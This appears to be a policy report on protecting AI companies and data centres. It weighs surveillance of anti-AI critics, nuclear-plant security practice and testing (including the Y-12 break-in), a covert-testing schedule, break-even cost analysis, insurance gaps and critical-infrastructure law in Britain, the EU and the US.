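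The reports vary in quality. One from western Pennsylvania warned, correctly, that states, criminals and extremists might target data centres. Tom's Hardware reported that one from New York predicted AI could fuel "large-scale protests that devolve into civil unrest" and extremist violence. That prediction treats protest as a step towards violence, with little evidence. Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* described a Virginia bulletin warning that anti-government extremists might carry out surveillance around technology sites, which may lead guards who read it to report anyone with a camera.

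A fusion centre in Philadelphia monitored social media criticism of data centres and concluded that extremists were "likely interested in targeting" the facilities, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A police spokesman told The Intercept that the fusion centre respects peaceful advocacy and exists to help people understand emerging threats (*Cops Are Spying on People Who Criticize AI Data Centers Online*).

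Private firms sell similar material, which gives them a financial reason to find many threats. Boguslaw reported in August that RANE, an intelligence company, had offered a federal energy regulator a report on "anti-technology sector sentiment", and that in a webinar its analysts had discussed protests by artists, unions and laid-off workers.

The latest argument is about information sharing between AI companies and government agencies. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wants more of it, and wants the government to list AI as critical infrastructure. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, argues that this would lead to more sharing of information on American citizens, and cites unnamed sources who say it would largely serve to monitor critics. ARI's stated concern is attacks that disable AI systems or hide malicious code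 in them, which has nothing to do with protest. But companies and agencies could also use a channel set up to report malicious code to share people's names, unless its rules forbid that.

#### The case for monitoring

Attackers often reveal their plans, and an AI company may be the first to see them, in a chat, a support request or a post that names its staff. The police may be unable to act unless the company reports them. Months before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, OpenAI banned the attacker's account but did not alert the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town.

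Monitoring can also protect people with no link to AI. According to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic reported a Florida woman in October who had allegedly threatened in a chat to shoot up a sheriff's office, and deputies arrested her at home. She told investigators she used Claude as a diary. Even if she didn't mean the threat, nobody could have known that from her messages, which also mentioned a new gun.

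If a security team waits for a crime before acting, the first crime may be one that kills someone. The team can see that a person's messages are escalating only if it has kept the earlier ones, so it has to keep some records on people who have done nothing illegal. Knowing about a protest in advance also lets a company keep its staff and the protesters apart, which makes a fight less likely.

#### The case against it

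Most Americans oppose having a data centre nearby, so a watch list based on hostility to AI could include most of the country. Nearly everyone on it would be harmless, and they would have no way to learn they were listed or to object. People who think a company or the police may be reading their posts will say less, including about real dangers. A company also gains when its critics fall silent, so it is a poor judge of which critics are dangerous.

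False official labels can do serious damage. During protests against a police training centre in Atlanta, which opponents called Cop City, affidavits against protesters, a legal observer and three people who ran a bail fund stated that the Department of Homeland Security had classified a protest movement as violent extremists. According to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2023), the department had not done so, though its bulletins lent the claim some credibility. The ACLU (2024), a civil liberties organisation, says abuse is widespread in fusion centres and wants states to leave them or sharply limit their involvement.

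AI makes the problem larger because it can infer people's politics and associations from bulk data, as Guariglia (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation warns, so a company could monitor a whole movement with a handful of staff. The law also pushes companies to report too much. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, pointed out that a company that stays silent faces liability if a crime follows, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*. A lawsuit over a needless police visit, by contrast, is unlikely to succeed.

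Monitoring campaigners can make staff less safe. Stop AI warned the police about its own former organiser, but campaigners who believe that a company keeps files on them will be slower to give such warnings.

### Rules that would answer both sides

Both cases are strong, but they are mostly about different people. The security case concerns those who threaten or prepare violence, while the civil liberties case mainly concerns everyone else. A company could keep the two apart with the following rules:

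1. Record when and where a protest will happen and how large it may be, but not who attends.
2. Open a file on a person only for a threat or for conduct that suggests preparation for violence, and write down the reason. Criticism, membership of a group and a peaceful sit-in are not enough.
3. Delete the file after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, unless there is new conduct or an open police case.
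4. Keep the files away from lobbyists, press officers and anyone who negotiates with unions.
5. Publish the threshold for calling the police, and call within the hour when a threat is urgent.
6. Have an outsider check a sample of files every year, and publish the number of files, police reports and known mistakes.
7. Hold hired intelligence firms to the same rules, and share nothing with the government that the company could not keep itself.

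Brinsa found no published threshold for Anthropic's reports to the police. Focal News reported that in the five cases that began in chats or customer support, Anthropic gave the police users' names and contact details, sometimes even though its own staff doubted the threat. In the August case, Boguslaw reported, Anthropic refused to show officers the messages, citing company policy. This left the police with a name and an accusation they had no way to judge, although withholding conversations does generally protect privacy. When a company names someone to the police, it should also hand over the threatening words, with enough context to understand them, and mention any doubts.

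Under the second rule, security staff would miss a man who attends every protest and grows angrier each time but never says anything threatening. They would probably miss him even if they watched every protester, because he would look much like thousands of others, but his friends might notice the change and report it.

Civil liberties groups could reply that a company can drop its own rules whenever they become inconvenient. Outside checks make that harder to hide, but only a law could prevent it. Government agencies could help by writing bulletins about crimes instead of beliefs. Guards can learn what to look for from a description of a recent arson attempt, but a bulletin about "anti-tech extremism" mostly encourages them to distrust people who hold certain views.

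## Security measures and tests borrowed from nuclear plants and other guarded sites

AI companies decide for themselves how to guard their buildings and whether to test the guards. American nuclear plants must follow federal rules on barriers, alarms and armed guards. Inspectors watch mock attacks on the plants, and the regulator can shut them down. This makes nuclear plants an obvious model for AI companies, but some of the plants' measures work only because of the properties of nuclear material or what the law allows.

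### How civil nuclear security works

The main international guidance comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), also known as INFCIRC/225/Revision 5, advises governments on how to protect nuclear material and sites. The agency cannot enforce these recommendations, but according to *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*, some agreements between two countries require the buyer to meet them for any material the seller supplies. American export rules, as reproduced by FindLaw, also require protection in the receiving country to be at least comparable to Revision 5.

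The IAEA is now revising the guidance. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats, wants the new version to draw on security practices in other industries, so nuclear plants may also adopt measures from elsewhere.

The guidance matches the level of protection to the harm that theft or sabotage could cause. For theft, it sorts nuclear material into three categories by type and quantity, because a thief with several kilograms of plutonium could do far more harm than one with a few grams. For sabotage, each government decides how large a release of radiation would be unacceptable, and plants where sabotage could cause a larger release need more protection.

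American plants apply the same idea within each site. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, part of 10 CFR 73, requires a "protected area" around the plant, and guards search nearly everyone who enters it. Inside are "vital areas" such as the reactor control room, and anyone trying to reach vital equipment must pass at least two barriers. Staff watch the alarms around the clock from two separate stations, which must be designed so that no single act within the design basis threat can disable both. An operator in one station cannot switch off a sensor without the agreement of the operator in the other, which protects against both corrupt and careless operators.

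The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checks all this through inspections, and its response to serious failures can go as far as ordering the plant to shut down. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* lists 162 security inspections in 2025, which produced 64 findings. Inspectors rated 62 of the findings as very low in significance. Findings fell 48% from the year before, but security may not have improved by that much, because the NRC also carried out fewer inspections and changed how it chose what to inspect.

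The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's June 2026 proposal would go further in grading security by consequence. A plant would be exempt from most of the physical security rule if its owner could show that no attacker within the design basis threat could cause a release above the dose limits, even if guards and operators did not intervene. This is reasonable in principle, since a target that attackers cannot exploit needs less guarding, but the result depends on where the regulator sets the limits. Lyman (2026) objects in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that terrorists could cause a meltdown as severe as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 without the NRC counting it as sabotage.

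### Guards who may use force

The current rule requires at least ten armed responders, who must stay inside the protected area at all times and have no other duties that could delay them. Filling ten posts around the clock takes 1,680 hours of work a week. If each guard is available for 36 hours a week (an invented figure) after leave and training, the plant needs about 47 people.

US plants must train their armed guards to use deadly force when the guards reasonably believe it is necessary to defend themselves or others, or when state or federal law otherwise permits it. Since 2005, federal law has let the NRC authorise some guards to carry weapons that state law would forbid. In Britain, an armed police force called the Civil Nuclear Constabulary guards the plants.

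A data centre could hire armed guards, but they would have less legal freedom to use force than guards at a nuclear plant. American states generally do not allow a private guard to kill someone merely to protect property. A saboteur in a reactor control room or an arsonist in an occupied computing hall endangers many people, but a thief walking out with a disk of model weights poses no immediate danger to anyone, even if someone could later use the model to do great harm. A guard who shot the thief might well be prosecuted.

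Armed guards make most sense at a remote campus, where violent attackers could do a lot of damage before the police arrive. They are a poor last line of defence against theft. They also create dangers in a city office, where a guard might, for example, mistake a protester or a confused visitor for an attacker.

### Force-on-force exercises

A force-on-force exercise is a test in which a mock attack team tries to get past a site's real guards. American law requires the NRC to conduct security evaluations that include such exercises at least once every three years. The format that the NRC used in 2025 had several stages:

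1. Inspectors spent a week at the plant, walking around it and talking through possible attacks over a model of the site.
2. They wrote attack scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses, with advice from serving members of the US military's special operations forces.
3. The mock attackers rehearsed for two weeks. Meanwhile, the plant prepared the safety controls and could object to anything it thought unrealistic or beyond the design basis threat.
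4. The attackers then tried to reach the plant's equipment and pretend to destroy enough of it to cause a release of radiation. Both sides used laser equipment in place of live fire, while a second, uninvolved guard force protected the real plant.
5. Inspectors judged the result, and the plant had to correct any weaknesses.

The NRC ran 33 exercises in 2025 and rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. An ineffective rating means that the guards failed to protect the target. Since 2018, the number of ineffective exercises has ranged from zero to two a year.

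Plants used to do much worse. According to Lyman, the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 operating plants by 1998, and the mock attackers had succeeded at 27 of them, or 47%. The NRC enlarged the attacking force after September 2001, so the later results probably reflect a real improvement, as Lyman accepts. The rates are not strictly comparable, because the older one is a share of plants and the newer ones are shares of exercises.

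The exercises still reveal problems that inspectors would be unlikely to find by reading a written plan. In its background to a 2026 policy proposal, for example, the NRC mentions advice to guards on how to move and identify targets without shooting each other.

Passing an exercise is limited evidence that a plant can stop an attack. A plant that would lose to one attack in five would still pass a single exercise 80% of the time and two exercises 64% of the time, and its next test could then be up to three years away.

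### The complaint that the exercises are too easy

The plant knows when the exercise will happen and hosts the people planning it. It receives the attack plans in advance so that it can prepare the safety controls. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, runs one team of mock attackers, and the plant owners Entergy and NextEra run the other, but NRC inspectors and military advisers supervise both.

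A mock attack on a nuclear plant requires some advance notice, because the guards carry real weapons and a surprise test could kill someone. The people who run the safety controls have to know the plan, but the defending guards do not. Because notice gives a plant time to prepare, a failure is more informative than a pass. The 27 plants that failed by 1998 had strengthened their security before the test, so they would probably have done worse on an ordinary night.

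The NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (February 2026) proposed changes that would make the tests less independent. Plants would write the detailed scenarios after the NRC had chosen the targets and lines of attack. Staff would stop using the words "effective" and "ineffective", and a failed exercise would no longer count as a violation. Staff also planned to consider an industry-developed scoring system to limit how difficult a scenario could be, and to stop testing some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly.

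The staff had serious reasons, since time-outs and simulated weapons can distort a result, and plant operators who fear a failing grade argue over the scenario instead of learning from it. But the staff acknowledged that the quality of scenarios could vary between plants, and that people might question a test designed by the company being tested.

The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners' decision of 2 April, approved the new roles and the softer way of describing results. It rejected the staff's request for two NRC-led exercises per inspection and kept one, alongside an inspection of an exercise run by the plant. After the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, the NRC will only observe one exercise run by the plant, a change also described in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

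Lyman calls this legally dubious and notes that the staff had not offered it as an option. The law requires the commission to "conduct" the evaluations and to limit conflicts of interest. It is debatable whether watching a plant test itself satisfies the law. The industry proposed something similar around 2000, and the officer who led the NRC's tests dismissed it as "rubber-stamping".

The NRC defends the wider changes by saying that inspectors based at each plant will keep watching daily operations while specialists examine a sample of activities in depth. These inspections could catch broken equipment and poor training sooner than a test every three years, but they would not show whether the guards can stop a determined attack.

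Removing the penalty for failing a test is a good idea if it makes guards and managers more honest about their weaknesses, but removing the test result is a bad idea because Congress and the public would no longer know how many plants had failed. An AI company could count its failures without punishing anyone for them, and have someone other than the site's managers choose the simulated attack.

### Covert tests at airports

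In a covert test, the testers behave like ordinary visitors or passengers, and the staff do not know a test is under way. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators from the Department of Homeland Security had taken mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The government replaced the acting head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and retrained its screeners. Two years later, ABC News reported that screeners were still failing around 80% of such tests.

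The trade magazine POWER contrasted these screeners with nuclear guards, who had failed only one of 23 exercises in 2014. The comparison is unfair to the screeners, who had to notice one dangerous item among thousands of harmless bags on an ordinary day, whereas the guards knew that an attack was coming. Nuclear guards might also have done worse in a surprise test of routine bag searches.

Covert tests achieve little if nobody fixes the weaknesses they find. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2019 that the TSA had entered nine weaknesses from its own covert tests into a formal repair process since 2015 but had not completed the process for any of them.

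Most AI offices and data centres can learn more from an unannounced test than from a mock battle. Their most likely failures are ordinary ones, such as an employee holding a door for a stranger or a guard ignoring an alarm, and a test that everyone expects will rarely reveal them.

### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Tennessee processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons, and planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012. Early on 28 July that year, peace activists Megan Rice, Michael Walli and Greg Boertje-Obed (Oak Ridge Today, 2012) got through its fences to the building that holds its highly enriched uranium. Rice was an 82-year-old nun (Liang, 2012, *Security Snafu*). The three defaced the outside of the building and hammered on its wall to protest against nuclear weapons, but never got inside. A jury convicted all three in 2013, and an appeals court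 overturned the most serious conviction, for sabotage, two years later.

*Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), by the Department of Energy's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, describes how the sensors detected three intruders and the guards knew at once that several alarms had gone off, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. One officer searched with a movable camera, against the rules, and missed the intruders even though they appeared in its picture. Another silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard the intruders hammering assumed it was maintenance workers, who they said often turned up at night without warning. The first officer to arrive told investigators that he had not noticed the three until they walked up to his vehicle and surrendered.

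A senior official told the Inspector General that false alarms, and the habit of sending an officer to check whenever equipment was broken, may have made the guards complacent.

A fixed camera covering the place where the activists entered had been out of service for about six months. Y-12 had not classed its cameras as critical, so repairs could wait, although at least one similar site did class them as critical. Staff who tested equipment checked only that it sent a signal, not that all its functions worked. One broken function would probably have revealed the intruders immediately if it had worked, and nobody knew how long it had been broken. Managers received a daily list of faulty equipment but did not work out the faults' combined effect.

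Responsibility was also split between two contractors. One ran the alarms and cameras, and the other employed the guards under a separate government contract. The guards' employer raised many concerns about new security equipment, but the other contractor put off addressing several of them. Federal officials said they could not order repairs as long as the contractors had identified the faults and had some substitute in place. The guards' employer had also cut patrols to save money.

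Y-12 nevertheless had excellent ratings, based largely on the contractors' assessments of themselves. A federal review in May 2012, two months before the break-in, had found a high probability of detecting intruders, but it covered only the alarm system. At a hypothetical site, sensors might notice 95% of intruders, a working camera might show the cause of the alarm half the time, and guards might act on what they see half the time. Guards would then act on about 24% of intrusions, but a test of the sensors alone would still show a 95% detection rate.

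After the break-in, the government put the guards under the main contractor, and Y-12 repaired its equipment and tried to reduce false alarms. Inspectors then returned to test the guards' knowledge. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Special Report* says that one inspector found a copy of the next day's test in a guard official's patrol vehicle, and that the email sending the test to the site for comment had given no clear instructions to keep it secret. The inspectors had to rewrite the test. In 2004 the Inspector General had confirmed that two Y-12 guards saw the scenarios of an earlier test in advance, and was told of similar cheating there going back to the mid-1980s.

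More equipment would not have solved these problems. *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, by the American watchdog group POGO, quotes an Inspector General's finding that the site had spent over $50 million on upgrades without a comprehensive way to integrate its security systems. An AI company that leases a building could easily end up in the same position if it combines the landlord's cameras, a contractor's guards and its own badge system. One person needs the authority to order fixes to all three, and to close a room until the fixes are complete.

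### The chemical programme that lapsed

For 16 years from 2007, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards regulated security at American sites that held large enough amounts of any of about 300 dangerous chemicals. The Department of Homeland Security sorted about 3,200 high-risk sites into four tiers. Each site had to write a security plan that met the performance standards for its tier, and the department approved the plan and inspected the site. It could fine a company that refused to comply or, as a last resort, order it to stop operating.

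The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator's objection blocked quick passage in the Senate. Congress had still not restored the authority two years later. The department kept a voluntary service called ChemLock, which offers advice, training and help with exercises.

The fences and cameras stayed in place after July 2023, but the department could no longer require companies to report chemicals, follow an approved plan or admit inspectors, and it could no longer fine them. It also stopped checking names against the government's list of suspected terrorists. It had checked thousands a month, and private employers cannot search that list themselves.

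This programme is a closer model for AI companies than nuclear regulation, because it covered many kinds of private site and let each choose how to meet a standard. It also shows how companies can prepare for the absence of a regulator. They can write drills, repair deadlines and inspections into contracts that remain in force if the law changes, but they cannot give themselves access to government watch lists or oblige careless competitors to do the same work.

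### What transfers to AI companies

Nuclear plants count their material, so any loss should eventually show up in the records, and radiation detectors can catch some stolen material on the way out. Neither method can catch someone copying model weights. The nearest equivalent is to measure and limit the data leaving the building. If, hypothetically, the weights took up two terabytes and the network let out only 20 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 100 days to send them. A thief could avoid that limit by carrying the weights out on a disk, so the company would also have to search people leaving the data hall.

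Workers at nuclear plants expect to be searched, and the plants get few casual visitors. AI researchers share ideas across desks, meet outsiders and work odd hours, so a laboratory should keep model weights out of the office and apply a nuclear plant's rules only in the few rooms from which people can access the weights.

The number of sites is another obstacle. The NRC carried out 18 force-on-force inspections in 2025. Testing each of the nearly 3,000 planned or unfinished American data centres every three years would take about 1,000 inspections a year. Limiting the tests to sites where an attack would do the most harm makes the job manageable. Perhaps a few dozen sites train the most capable models or store their weights, and testing those every three years would take about ten inspections a year.

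The lack of a regulator matters most, because many of the other measures depend on one. A plant's managers fix a fault partly because an inspector may find it. Customers and investors could apply some of the same pressure, as exporting countries do when they insist on the IAEA's recommendations. For example, a laboratory could refuse to store its model weights with any cloud company that will not accept outside tests. A regulator's power to shut a site is much harder to replace, because a company that can overrule its own security chief will be tempted to do so just before a product launch.

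| Measure | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Protection graded by consequence | Transfers | Lets a company concentrate on the few sites and rooms whose loss would be worst |
| Vital areas inside a protected area | Transfers with changes | Works for computing halls and rooms with access to weights, but cooling equipment has to stand outside |
| Two alarm stations, each checking the other | Transfers with changes | The second can be at another site if the link between them is reliable |
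| Written agreements with police on response times | Transfers | Costs little, and most data centres rely on the police anyway |
| Armed guards on site | Transfers with changes | Useful at remote campuses against violence, but the law limits force against a thief |
| Counting material to detect theft | Fails for weights, transfers for disks and chips | A copied file leaves nothing missing |
| Force-on-force exercises | Transfers with changes | Worthwhile at the most important sites, with theft by an employee as one of the scenarios |
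| Covert tests | Transfers | Suits offices and shared buildings, where ordinary carelessness is the main weakness |
| Checks against government watch lists | Fails without a law | Private employers have no access |
| A regulator that can shut the site | Fails for now | No agency sets the standard, and an internal rule is easier to override |

The grid security rule is a useful intermediate case because it requires an outside party to check the owner's assessment but does not place inspectors at every substation.

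### A testing schedule

An AI company with a large campus and a city office could start with the following schedule and adjust it as results come in.

| When | Test | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | Check that cameras, sensors and door alarms around sensitive rooms work fully | Each fault has a repair deadline and a named person responsible for it |
| Every month | Set off an alarm at a random hour without telling the guards | A guard finds the cause and calls for help within the time the site's plan assumes |
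| Every three months | Have outsiders try to enter offices and computing sites without permission, and leave a harmless dummy recorder in a meeting room | Staff report the stranger, and someone finds the recorder within a set time |
| Twice a year | Rehearse an attack with the police, once at night | Officers reach the right gate, and staff know whether to stay or leave |
| Every year | Run a force-on-force exercise at each site that holds the most valuable weights, and have an authorised employee try to take out a dummy file | Guards stop the attackers before they reach the target, and the file stays inside |
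| Every three years | Let an outside organisation choose the attacks, run the exercise and report to the board | The outsiders find no serious weakness that the company's own tests had missed |
| After a move, a new contractor or a serious fault | Repeat every test that the change could affect | The same standard as before |

Covert testers need written permission from both the building's owner and the company that hired them. In 2019, police in Iowa arrested two security testers inside a county courthouse. The state's court administration had hired them, but the county owned the building and its sheriff had not agreed to the test. Prosecutors dropped the charges several months later. Testers should also carry a phone number that someone will answer at night, and they should never surprise armed guards or visit employees' homes.

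Managers should tell staff that tests happen, without saying when. If an employee lets a tester in, managers should explain what went wrong, and the door may also need improving. If the company disciplines people for failing, their colleagues will start warning each other when they recognise a tester, and the results will improve without any improvement in security.

The schedule could keep guards so busy with tests that they neglect their work, especially at a small site. A company short of staff should keep the daily checks and surprise alarms and cut back on the larger exercises. Those two tests would have found most of the failures at Y-12.

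### Signs that a test was made to be passed

A board member or customer who receives a good result should ask how the company obtained it. Several things should make them suspicious:

- Extra guards were on duty that day, or the equipment had just come back from repair. The result then describes the site at its best.
- The people who took the test had seen the scenario, or worked closely with someone who had.
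- The manager responsible for the site chose the attack, or decides whether the testers get another contract.
- The test covered one component, such as the sensors, but the company quotes the result for the whole site.
- The testers followed the same route as last year, or left out a kind of attack because the site could not handle it.
- After a failure, managers blamed the artificial conditions and did not repeat the test. Exercises do go wrong, but the remedy is to run them again.
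- The company reports how many weaknesses it found and not how many it has fixed and tested again.

An unbroken run of passes also needs a closer look. If staff stop all 20 of the testers' covert attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, because a site with that rate would have about a 5% chance of stopping all 20. After a year with no failures, the company should give the testers more time and more information about the site.

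## How much to spend and who should pay

Nobody knows the chance of an attack well enough to calculate the ideal amount to spend on security. It is easier to use break-even analysis, which calculates how likely an attack would have to be for a measure to be worth its price. An owner who can't tell whether the chance is 1% or 3% a year may still be sure that it is below 20%, and can then reject a measure that is worth buying only above 20%.

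### Break-even analysis

*Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (Mueller and Stewart, 2014) uses four quantities to assess a security measure: the loss from a successful attack, the chance of such an attack, the share of that risk the measure removes, and the measure's cost. The measure breaks even when the chance of a successful attack equals the measure's cost divided by the product of the loss and the share of risk removed.

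Suppose a measure costs $20 million a year and halves the risk of a $2 billion loss. It is worth the money if, without it, the chance of a successful attack would be more than 2% a year (20 ÷ (2,000 × 0.5)), or one attack every 50 years on average. That is far above the known rate of serious plots against ordinary American data centres, but it may be realistic for a few famous or exposed sites.

If the company can move its work to another site (failover), the loss falls to $500 million, and the same measure breaks even at a chance of 8%. The company should therefore test each measure against the loss that remains after the others. If the true chance is 4%, failover saves an average of $60 million a year and costs $30 million a year. Adding the first measure would save only another $10 million and cost $20 million.

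Mueller and Stewart applied the method to the rise in American domestic counter-terrorism spending after September 2001, which they put at $75 billion a year. Assuming that money halved the risk, it would break even only if the country would otherwise have suffered 300 attacks a year as costly as the Boston Marathon bombing, which they judged implausible. The FBI's $3 billion for counter-terrorism was easier to justify. If it removed 90% of the risk, it would break even by preventing one attack on the scale of 11 September every 60 years.

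Whether that justifies the FBI's budget depends on whether 11 September was a freak event, which the arithmetic can't show. The method is more useful for comparing measures. Mueller and Stewart cite a study of shopping centres in which reporting suspicious packages, the cheapest measure, reduced risk by 60%, while costly bag searches reduced it by 15%. An AI company should probably fix its alarms and set up a phone number for reporting threats before it buys scanners.

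### Losses that are hard to price

Analysts often value a life at $6–7 million, according to Mueller and Stewart, and a study for the Department of Homeland Security suggested doubling this for deaths from terrorism. These figures are a poor guide to whether to protect a single threatened person. If protecting an executive's home costs $1 million a year and halves the risk of one death, it breaks even when the yearly chance of that death without protection is 29%, or 14% with the doubled value. No decent employer would wait for a risk that high before providing protection. A company owes protection to anyone who faces a credible threat, and should use the calculation to choose how to provide it.

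The loss from stolen model weights is even harder to estimate. The company might lose $1 billion in sales, but a thief who used the model for large cyberattacks could cause $100 billion of damage to other people. For the $20 million measure, those two figures give break-even chances of 4% and 0.04%. An analyst should show managers the whole range, because a single figure would hide how much the result depends on the assumed loss.

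A security measure is less beneficial if attackers switch to other targets. If a quarter of the attacks it prevents at one site happen elsewhere and do as much harm, the measure removes only 37.5% of the total risk instead of 50%, and the break-even chance rises from 2% to about 2.7%. The owner may not care about attacks that move to a competitor's site. Mueller and Stewart think a dedicated terrorist would easily find another target, so they expect security to deter mainly less committed people. Research on displacement, however, suggests that often only some of the attacks move elsewhere.

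### Why companies spend too little or too much

A company spends too little when other people bear much of the loss. If it would suffer only $500 million of the $2 billion loss, its break-even chance is 8%, compared with 2% for society as a whole. If the chance is between 2% and 8%, a sensible company would refuse to buy protection that the public needs. Losses to others could be large, because banks, hospitals and pipelines increasingly rely on the same data centres, as a former homeland security official told Bloomberg Government.

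Contracts can move some of this loss back to the company. Amazon gave customers $150 million in credits after the Gulf strikes, according to Moneywise's *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers*. But a credit for cloud services doesn't repay a shop for a week of lost sales, and the shop's customers have no contract with Amazon.

Fear, by contrast, can lead managers to spend too much. In an abstract that Schneier (2011) reproduces in *Counterterrorism Security Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Mueller and Stewart accuse American officials of fixating on worst cases and adding probabilities instead of multiplying them. Suppose that a site has a 10% chance of being attacked in a given year, that an attacker has a 20% chance of getting inside, and that an attacker who gets inside has a 10% chance of reaching the computing hall. The chance of all three is 0.2%, but a manager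 who has just watched a data centre burn on the news may plan as if an attacker were certain to reach the hall. Managers also know that people will blame them for an attack but rarely for an unnecessary fence.

An executive at Salute, which sells security to data centres, told Bloomberg Government in April 2026 that enquiries had risen sharply in recent weeks. Some sites had bought robot guard dogs. If sites made these purchases in response to the Gulf strikes, they spent part of the money on the wrong threat, because robot dogs can't stop drones.

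### What insurers cover

Insurance spreads a loss, and an insurer can encourage better protection by charging careful owners less. However, standard commercial property policies typically exclude terrorism and war, according to Lockton's *Physical damage and business interruption*, an explainer by an insurance broker. Owners have to buy specialist cover, and each kind leaves gaps:

| Type of cover | What it pays for | Main gap |
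|---|---|---|
| Sabotage and terrorism | Damage from attacks with a political, ideological or religious motive | Attacks with another motive, or none that anyone can establish |
| War risk | Damage from wars and major military conflict | Lesser violence, such as a riot or a lone arsonist |
| US terrorism insurance programme | Attacks in the United States that the government certifies as terrorism | Sites abroad and attacks the government does not certify |
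| Political violence | A wider range, from riots to war | Often income lost without damage to the owner's property |
| Non-damage business interruption | Income lost when nothing on the site is broken | The damage itself |

The attacker's motive could make it harder to claim on insurance in several of the cases described earlier. The FBI found no broader political aim behind the Nashville bombing, so a sabotage and terrorism policy might not have paid. In the Polish Starlink case, an insurer might argue that a fire set for Russian intelligence was an act of war. Certification is also uncertain, since the US Treasury never certified the Boston Marathon bombing as an act of terrorism.

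An attack on a substation could shut down a data centre without damaging it. Damage-based insurance policies rarely cover such outages, according to *The data center risk that rarely triggers a damage-based policy* (Wood, 2026). Three financial regulators have each answered the problem differently, without settling who pays.

War insurance in the Gulf abruptly became more expensive and more limited after the strikes there. An executive at the broker Aon said in *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (Hoffman, 2026) that the price of a $100 million war and terrorism policy in the region rose from $250,000 to $5 million a year. The most cover a developer could buy for one property fell from $3 billion to about $100 million.

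An insurer with no expenses would break even if it paid out in full once every 20 years at the new price, compared with once every 400 years at the old one. The difference shows how far insurers had changed their minds, but these figures are not estimates of the risk, because insurers also charge for expenses, profit and the danger that one war will produce many claims at once. The limit on cover matters even more than the price, since the owner of a $3 billion site could now insure only a thirtieth of it.

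Reports differ on how easily developers can get insurance. *Data centers have an insurance problem* (McDonnell, 2026) reports that developers face sceptical insurers. The broker Willis says enough cover is available, according to InsuranceERM's *Data centre insurance capacity hits $15bn but fresh cedant approach needed*. But Willis earns money by arranging cover, and $15 billion is less than half the estimated cost of OpenAI's Abilene campus. Insurers also worry about concentrated risks. *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped* (Rosanes, 2026) describes research by the broker Howden, which found that disaster, war and liability risks were building up in ways that separate insurance programmes do not capture.

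Emily Harding of CSIS suggests that the US government could act as a backup insurer if companies can't collect insurance for damage from acts of war. Britain has had a similar scheme for terrorism since 1993, set up after IRA bombings in the City of London. Insurers pay into a common fund, Pool Re, which the Treasury guarantees. Free backup insurance would reward companies for building within missile range, so the government should charge more for riskier sites.

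Leeds Beckett University's *Investor Compensation for Amazon Data Centre Strikes in the Iran War* (2026) considers investment treaties between states as another source of money. Under these treaties, an investor normally claims against the host country, which usually owes reasonable care rather than a guarantee of safety. A company could argue for years over whether the host's air defences were good enough.

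### What Britain and the EU have done

A government that thinks companies spend too little can list data centres as critical infrastructure. Britain did so in September 2024, putting them alongside energy and water. The listing gave the industry a dedicated team of officials and the promise of priority help in a crisis, but imposed no new legal duties. The government proposed such duties 14 months later in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require data centres of at least one megawatt, or ten if a company runs the site only for itself, to manage risks and report serious incidents.

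Under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022, governments had until July 2026 to identify the organisations that provide essential services. Those organisations must assess their risks, protect their sites and report serious disruptions. The directive includes digital infrastructure among its sectors but exempts it from most of these duties because a separate cybersecurity directive, NIS2, already applies. NIS2 requires companies to protect the physical surroundings of their systems, but this is a small part of a law mainly about networks.

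Germany's parliament passed its version of the directive, the KRITIS umbrella law, in January 2026, weeks after arsonists blacked out part of Berlin. The law normally applies to facilities that serve at least 500,000 people. Like the directive, it leaves IT and telecoms mostly to cybersecurity law. A German data centre may gain more from what the law requires of its power company than from what it requires of the data centre itself.

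The directive also lets governments fund critical organisations where the public interest justifies it, within the EU's limits on state aid. This makes sense for a water company that cannot raise its prices, but few owners of large data centres could make the same case.

### The American debate

The United States has 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and neither AI nor data centres are among them. The American Security Project complains that, as a result, no federal agency is responsible for studying new risks to data centres or leading the response to an attack. In *The Invisible Backbone* (August 2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the president to add the whole AI sector to the list, including model developers, data centres and chipmakers.

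It applies four tests from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA): whether a sector performs a common function, whether its disruption would do debilitating harm, whether existing rules are inadequate, and whether the sector would benefit from government coordination. The case is fairly strong on the first three. Companies have commercial reasons to protect their own secrets, but this protection "stops at the firm's perimeter", and an attack on a shared provider can harm many sectors at once.

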